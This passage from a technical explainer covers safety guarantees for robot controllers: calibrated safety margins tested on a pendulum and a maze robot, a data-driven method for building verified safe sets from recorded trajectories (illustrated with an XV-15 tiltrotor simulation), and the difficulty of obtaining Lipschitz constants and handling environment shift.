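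The researchers tested it on a simulated pendulum that had to balance and on a robot in a maze with 17 round obstacles. The table gives the results of the last episode, based on 100 runs for the pendulum and 500 for the maze:

| Rule for the margin | Pendulum: margin | Coverage | Stable runs | Maze: margin | Coverage | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 36% | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
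| Calibrate once | 0.5271 | 98% | 100% | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate, no allowance | 0.5272 | 99% | 100% | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate with allowance | 0.5282 | 100% | 100% | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

For the pendulum, calibrating once was enough. In the maze, a 6% larger margin raised the coverage from 66.8% to 99.8%, although every run with any of the three margins was safe. The table doesn't measure progress through the maze, but the barrier condition shows how the margins restrict the robot's movement. The centres of two neighbouring obstacles are 1.39 m apart, with a 58 cm gap between their safety circles. With a margin of 2.380, the model predicts that the filter will keep the robot at least 0.79 m from one centre and 0.63 m from the other, which would close the gap. With a margin of 2.246, the gap would stay open by less than 1 cm.

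### A safe set from recorded trajectories

Recorded runs can also show where the robot can stay safe, and *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) calculates this without first training a model.

The usual calculation gives every state a safety score that is zero or positive if the robot can avoid the unsafe region from there. It relies on the *Hamiltonian*, the fastest rate at which any permitted command can raise the score at a given state. Calculating the Hamiltonian normally requires the exact dynamics. Choi and colleagues replace it with a lower estimate based on recorded states xᵢ, the commands given there and the resulting velocities vᵢ. If p is the slope of the score at state x, the estimate is

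max over i of (p · vᵢ − L · ‖x − xᵢ‖ · ‖p‖),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics with respect to the state.

Suppose a recorded command moved a robot away from a wall at 50 cm per second, and L is 2 per second. In a state 10 cm from the recorded one, the same command is guaranteed to move the robot away at 30 cm per second or faster. In a state 25 cm away, the guaranteed speed is zero, so this record no longer helps. The formula uses whichever record gives the best guarantee.

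The estimate is never above the true Hamiltonian, so if L is valid, the calculated safe set lies entirely inside the true one. A new record can raise the estimate but never lower it, so more data can enlarge the safe set but never shrink it, and a larger set gives the robot more room to move. A smaller valid L can also enlarge the set, because each record then covers a larger area. Unlike conformal prediction, the method doesn't require future runs to resemble past ones, since L covers the states between records.

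The robot can collect the data without leaving the set it has already verified:

1. Start in a small region where a known backup controller keeps the robot safe.
2. Begin new runs near the edge of the current safe set, where extra data help most.
3. Explore freely, but switch to a safe recorded command when the score approaches zero.
4. Recalculate the safe set with the new data and repeat.

Choi and colleagues simulated this for the XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to change from hovering to forward flight. Its climb or descent angle had to stay within 15 degrees. The data came from 430 one-second flights, about seven minutes of flying. After 20 rounds, every experiment had been safe, and the verified set covered 51.6% of the true safe set's volume, which left almost half of the safe states off limits.

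With only three state variables, the calculation took about 40 minutes per round on a graphics processor, and the amount of computation rises steeply as variables are added. The theory also assumes that the recorded velocities are exact and the dynamics are free of randomness. Gusts or sensor noise would need an additional allowance.

### Where the constants come from

Calibration replaces an assumed limit on the error with a measured one, but all these methods still need Lipschitz constants to apply that measurement to new behaviour or states. Choi and colleagues estimated theirs from flight data and acknowledge that a tight value may be hard to obtain in advance.

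For reactions between a robot and people, calculated constants can be too large to use. In the pedestrian simulation, the formula gives a β of about 190 as long as the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 m apart. Changing the car's speed commands by 1 cm per second would then require an allowance of 1.9 m, although the car would be at most 5 cm from its old path. κ would stay below 1 only if a 1 m change in the margin altered the commands by less than about 5 mm per second. The simulation therefore presumably used a much smaller, estimated κ.

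Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest such estimates as the practical alternative. The software plans with a range of margins and uses the steepest observed change in the commands and in the other agents' paths as the estimate. Under certain assumptions about the data, the estimate is a valid bound with a stated confidence, but including it lowers the confidence of the whole guarantee. Like other slopes estimated from samples, it can miss a steeper region.

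Estimating β for real people is harder still. The bound compares how the same person, with the same intentions, would respond to two different plans. A simulator can replay that person exactly, but this is impossible on a real street. The range of margins also has to include small ones, so the robot would have to drive close to people before anyone knew whether that was safe.

No value of β covers changes that the robot didn't cause. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the things that can differ between calibration and use. If the hospital robot's margin comes from runs on quiet afternoons, the 90% does not apply when the corridor fills with visitors, even if the robot drives exactly as before.
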